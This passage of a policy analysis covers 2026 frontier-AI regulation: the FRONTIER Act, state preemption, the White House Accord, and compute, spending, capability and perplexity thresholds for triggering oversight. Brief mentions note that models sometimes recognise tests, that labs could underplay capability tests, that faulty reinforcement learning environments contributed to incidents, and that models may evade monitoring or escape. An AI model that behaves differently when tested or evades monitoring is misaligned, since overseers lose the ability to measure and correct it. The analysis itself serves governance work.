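The power to act this quickly could save lives in an emergency, but a vindictive official could also use it to shut down a lab's main product for six weeks. The bill would partly guard against this by requiring the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days and barring a second provisional order on the same facts. The Secretary would also have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. But the Secretary would choose the hearing officer, so a lab might reasonably doubt that it would get a fair hearing before the case reached court.

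The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Critics of Anthropic's draft disliked a similar clause. The clause is less of a drawback for the public in the FRONTIER Act, because the procedure is much easier to use than the one in Anthropic's draft.

A company that broke an order could face a civil penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties would have little effect on open weights, because an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them.

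### State laws and the thresholds

The preemption clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate the people who use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause's wording is less clear, because a court might question whether an obligation California created in 2025 is "new".

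The July text drops the three-year limit that Roll Call reported in the June draft. In most respects, the states would be giving up weaker rules for stronger ones. One exception is SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies to anything a frontier developer says. The federal ban would cover only false statements that a company knowingly made in the report accompanying a release, so it would not cover a misleading risk report published between releases. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it falls outside the three areas. The federal bill has no such protection.

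The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, presumably to release companies from the rules as large training runs become ordinary. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, but those improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

The other laws are at least as flexible. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

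### Where the bill stands

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and in September the bill was still in the first, Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Every pending bill expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control. That may suit Trahan, a Democrat, better than Obernolte, but the preemption clause will probably be harder to keep. The same deadline applies to the Senate's AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing before a model's release. An advocate for AI safety laws discusses that bill in Fortune (2026).

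### The White House Accord

While Congress waited, the Trump administration asked companies for promises, and on 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord's name is broader than it sounds.

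On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company could pick a lenient auditor and still meet the deadline. But the Accord is much faster than the laws, since Illinois won't require an audit until 2028 and the FRONTIER Act would allow at least a year. The Accord also includes Nvidia, which the state laws would cover only if it trained a frontier model itself.

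The Accord does not penalise a company that misses a date. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives its customers, so it might act against a lab that announced an audit and never held one. But a lab that openly withdrew would probably face only embarrassment.

### What no binding rule reaches

From January, an American lab will be able to finish training a model and immediately use it to build a successor. The lab will only have to send officials a confidential summary of any risk assessment, up to three months later. If it never sells the model in Europe, the AI Act will probably add no requirements. The last column of the table lists what neither the state laws nor the AI Act requires. The FRONTIER Act would fill some of these gaps if Congress passed it, but it would limit AI-run research only in an emergency.

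| Activity | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (not passed) | White House Accord (voluntary) | Beyond any binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Registration in New York | Notice to the Commission; documentation | Registration; emergency stop | No dated promise | Permission to start; any limit on size or pace |
| Security of weights | Lab describes its own measures | "Adequate" protection | Minimum requirements for the lab's plan | No dated promise | A specific standard of protection |
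| Internal use | Plan and confidential summaries | Mostly exempt before release | Plan, summaries and licensed evaluators; emergency stop | Standards for internal controls due in January | A test the model must pass first |
| AI-run research | Only if the lab links it to a listed catastrophe | Mostly exempt before release | Only through the rules on internal use | No dated promise | Any limit on using a model to build its successor |
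| Release | Published report; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Testing and risk reduction; Commission can restrict sale | Published report and licensed evaluators; emergency stop | Outside auditor by 31 December | Approval in advance |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours or 15 days, usually only after injury or disaster | Report without undue delay | Report within 72 hours, injury or not | No dated promise | Many escapes and thefts that injure nobody |

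## What a precise rule would have to specify

A bill could try to close the largest of these gaps by barring labs from using a dangerous model to build its successor. Courts would then have to decide which companies count as labs, how dangerous a model must be for the ban to apply, and who has to prove it. The labs' proposals often leave these questions open. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on.

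### Companies, models or activities

A rule can apply to a company, to a model or to something the company does. Dean W. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They think rules based on models' characteristics may quickly go out of date and would be hard for a regulator to keep revising. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their risky products change quickly.

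Some duties make sense only if they apply to a whole company rather than to individual models. Network security is one, because a thief who gets into a lab's network can take any model there. Whistleblower protection is another, because an employee who reports a danger needs it whichever model is involved. But a rule that covers only large companies would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it wouldn't specify which of a large company's models need testing.

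In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose regulating an activity, the use of computing to make models more capable. Each lab would log all its computing by workload and publish the share that goes to this activity. In their illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because labs would have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a lab that reported 20% might be using 26%. Someone would also have to classify work that serves two purposes, such as a tool that catches an agent's mistakes, which makes the agent safer but also easier to sell.

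A good law would probably apply requirements for security and risk plans to the company, testing requirements to the model, and any limit on AI-run research to the activity itself.

### Counting computation

Compute thresholds entered American policy in October 2023 with an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump later revoked, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The usual estimate of the computation used in training is:

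FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. To predict a token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Here are the totals for two models that each learn from 20 trillion tokens:

- **One trillion parameters:** 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP
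- **50 billion parameters:** 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The larger model is just above the American threshold of 10²⁶, while the smaller one is below even the European threshold of 10²⁵. But size can be misleading, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would get the lower total.

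*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for this measure because computation correlates with capability and risk, a lab can count it early, and outsiders can verify it. Because computation is an imperfect guide to risk, the paper recommends it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

Distillation makes a compute threshold a weaker filter. Suppose the larger model generates a trillion tokens of answers, and its developer trains the smaller one on them. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the extra training takes 3 × 10²³. Even if the law adds both to the smaller model's original training, the total is only 8.3 × 10²⁴. The law could cover the smaller model by also counting the larger model's training, but it would then cover every harmless small model trained on a large one's answers.

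More efficient algorithms have a similar effect. If efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a lab could match the larger model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about three months, and with less than 10²⁵ after a little over three and a half years. LawAI warned in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that both distillation and better algorithms could make compute thresholds obsolete.

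This may already have happened to the 10²⁶ threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure in December that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. But if most were below the threshold, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish reports when it released them. The disclosure also weakens Sacks's complaint that a threshold of 10²⁵ is a hundred times too low, because some of the models that advanced the frontier were apparently within a factor of ten of that threshold.

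The count also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. The 50-billion-parameter model needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens, and a thousand times as many to write a million tokens of reasoning. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but the training total stays the same.

### Revenue and spending

Accountants already check a company's revenue and spending, and better algorithms don't make those figures obsolete. Spending on AI is a better guide to danger than revenue, because a lab can build a very capable model before it sells anything.

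Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising federal bill on frontier AI so far. But he wants Congress to change the bill's test for the largest labs so that meeting either the revenue or the spending threshold is enough, rather than both. The bill would then cover a lab that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing, though it still wouldn't cover a company with 20 employees and a dangerous distilled model.

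### Testing what a model can do

OpenAI has asked for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". King suggests a modest version, in which the Commerce Department would choose several benchmarks and the law would cover any model that scored high on any one of them, however little computation the model had used.

A capability test measures something close to what the public fears, such as whether a model can break into a network. But the score depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a task with a simple instruction may succeed with better tools and a hundred attempts, and a lab facing a legal limit would have little reason to make those attempts. Models also sometimes recognise tests, as AISI found with Claude, and testers can't check for abilities that nobody has thought of.

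Labs already set themselves thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic chose a factor of two and OpenAI a factor of five, according to *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on LessWrong. OpenAI's threshold also requires the faster pace to last for several months. Six months at five times the old pace would produce two and a half years of progress before the threshold took effect, though the essay's figure is roughly three years.

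Even a clear numerical threshold leaves room for dispute. METR's reasonable estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the company could have defended a figure above or below two. The essay concludes that independent bodies should decide when a lab has crossed a threshold, and METR's experience supports that conclusion.

### OpenAI's proposed measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure into the typical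 probability that the model gave the correct token, assuming a natural logarithm.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants labs to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A lab can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before anyone could use the model to attack a network. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of computation misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers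 perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures, and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computation alone.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on his reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

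Kaplan also thinks a lab could easily change its training to make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. A limit might also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

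A limit on average log-perplexity per token would be hard to apply across labs because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 1,170. If one lab splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their averages per token are 0.90 and 0.65, and only the second lab appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this.

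OpenAI also measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Another lab's model might do worse on that code only because that lab's programmers write differently, so an outside body would need to keep a secret set of texts and score every lab's models on it.

Low perplexity does not guarantee correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts one sequence confidently and correctly, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong with very low perplexity. For example, a model that gives nine correct tokens a probability of 99% each and the tenth 20% has a log-perplexity of 0.17. A model that gives all ten 60% has a worse score, 0.51, even though it would get every token right and the first model would probably get one wrong, which can matter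 a great deal in a computer program.

The proposal is still some evidence that OpenAI would accept a limit on its own work. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a limit at 0.70 might restrict OpenAI fairly soon. But Pachocki gave that range as a forecast, not as a proposed limit.

| Measure | When a lab knows the result | What it misses | How a lab could get around it |
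|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Distilled models, better algorithms, long reasoning | Distil a larger model |
| Revenue | After closing its accounts | Labs with nothing to sell | Delay sales |
| Company's spending on AI | After closing its accounts | Small companies with dangerous models | Move work to a separate company |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Abilities nobody tests for | Make little effort to bring out the model's abilities |
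| Perplexity | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | Train so that the score looks worse |
| Share of computing spent on capabilities | Continuously | Ideas that need little computing | Label the work as safety research |

A law would need more than one measure. Spending is best for choosing which companies to regulate, and computation or perplexity can show early that a model is powerful. Only a capability test comes close to showing that a model is dangerous, so the power to block a model should depend mainly on these tests.

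### Which harms count and how much proof is enough

The American laws and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophe by deaths, injuries or property damage in a single incident. If a swarm of agents broke into 1,000 companies and did $2 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the usual threshold. But if each break-in counted as a separate incident, none would come close to the threshold. A bill should specify that attacks with a common cause count as one incident.

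The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, which is sensible because a model adds little danger by repeating what people can find in a library. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the government could use a model in ways that would count as a catastrophic risk if a company did the same.

How much proof a law should demand before blocking a model depends on what a mistake would cost. If a block would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when:

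probability of the harm > cost of the delay ÷ damage from the harm

If a two-month delay cost $3 billion and the harm would cost $100 billion, a 3% chance would justify the delay. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, 0.3% would be enough. The ordinary standard in an American civil case is "more likely than not", or above 50%. A court that required the government to prove a catastrophe to that standard would allow almost every dangerous release. The law should therefore allow a small chance of a very large harm to justify a delay, but require good evidence of that chance.

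Before release, the lab should have to produce the evidence, because it knows the model best and because officials can end a delay but may not be able to undo a release. Once customers depend on the model, a shutdown would hurt them too, so it is fairer to require the government to produce the evidence for shutting it down.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to give written reasons for an order and to say what the lab must do to have it lifted. The Secretary would also have to apply any relevant testing methods the Secretary had published. But a Secretary who had published no methods could skip that step, so the bill should set a deadline for publishing them.

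### Who decides and who checks the evaluators

Evaluators should report on a model, and a public official should decide whether to block it. The official answers to voters and courts and may have access to secret intelligence. The evaluator has the technical skill and, with enough access, sees what happens inside the lab.

King expects competition to improve the evaluators, because no lab would want a slow, incompetent or expensive one. Competition would probably make them faster and cheaper, but a lab also has reason to prefer a lenient evaluator. The government's power to take away licences would help, though the government might act too late. Assigning evaluators to labs at random, which Anthropic suggested in June, deals with the problem more directly because an evaluator can't win business by being lenient.

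GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which officials trust labs to design their own safety practices but can verify the labs' claims. To do that, officials need the right to see the test results, not just a lab's summary, and to have someone other than the lab repeat the tests.

### Exemptions and updates

Europe's exemption for research before release covers small experiments, but it may also cover a powerful model that a lab uses only internally. A narrower exemption could end when a lab connects the model to the internet or starts using it for the company's work. A university could still test a model in an isolated environment without paperwork, but the exemption would not cover a lab that used a model for months to build its successor.

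An agency should be able to change any number in the law. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review its thresholds at least every two years, but they could only raise them. King wants officials to be able to lower the compute threshold too. Congress could also have the compute threshold halve every year, to keep up with better algorithms, unless the agency decided otherwise. The public would then not have to keep arguing for a lower threshold, because labs would have to make the case for a higher one.

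California is already revisiting its approach. On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Four cases

The table shows whether four possible triggers would reach models that lawmakers might worry about.

| Case | 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 billion in AI spending | Dangerous capability | Perplexity limit |
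|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large lab's unreleased model | Usually | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it before internal use | Yes |
| A startup's version of an open-weight model | Depends on whose computation counts | No | Yes | Only if the original was over the limit |
| A small distilled model | No | Only if a large company made it | Yes | Probably not |
| A foreign open-weight model | Often | Often | Yes, but perhaps only after publication | Yes, but perhaps only after publication |

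Any of the four measures can cover an unreleased model, but the law must say when the duty begins. If it requires a test "before release", a lab can use the model internally for a year without testing it. Requiring the test "before first internal use" would make the lab test the model before its researchers use it to develop the next one.

If a startup trains the trillion-parameter model on another 2 billion tokens of legal documents, it uses 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the original total. The FRONTIER Act counts computing from the original training run as well as later changes, but it is unclear whether that applies when another company did the original work. If it does, the startup would have to publish a report and meet a 72-hour deadline for incidents after spending perhaps $7,000 to $20,000 on computing.

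A better rule would count only the startup's own computation and make the original developer test what happens when someone tries to remove the model's safeguards. A startup that deliberately trained the model to design pathogens should still fall under the capability rule.

A rule based on spending covers a small distilled model if a large lab makes it. If a small company makes one from the answers of a large lab's model, only a capability test would reveal the danger. The company could run a cheap screening test and send the model to a government tester if the result was worrying. This would miss companies that skipped the screening, so the government should also test popular small models itself.

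A foreign model can exceed every threshold and still go unregulated, because an American agency has little power over a company with no staff or property in the United States. The agency can regulate American companies that offer the model to customers, but it can't stop people from downloading it. CAISI already compares American and foreign models, so it could at least warn hospitals and power companies what to prepare for. Restricting the model itself would require an agreement with the developer's government. Without one, an American lab can fairly object that a strict rule would bind it but not its foreign rivals.

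### The clauses that matter most

A company that asks for regulation could make its request checkable with six clauses:

1. **Coverage:** the spending or revenue that brings a company under the law, and the test result that brings in a smaller one.
2. **Timing:** whether the duty begins before training, before internal use or before release, and what is exempt.
3. **Failure:** the dangers that count, the tests for them and the result that a model must not reach.
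4. **Consequence:** who can stop the work, on what proof and how quickly, and what a company pays for ignoring the order.
5. **Evaluators:** who licenses, assigns, pays and can dismiss them.
6. **Revision:** who can change the numbers, in both directions, and by what date they must review them.

Amodei's waiting period covers much of this, but he has not said how much more capable a model must be for the wait to apply. Pachocki's proposal includes a measure and an example of a safety milestone, but no limit, judge or penalty.

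Once all six clauses are filled in, an outsider could apply the rule to the models the company built in the past year and count how many it would have delayed or stopped. If the count is zero, the company has asked for a rule that would have required little more than paperwork.
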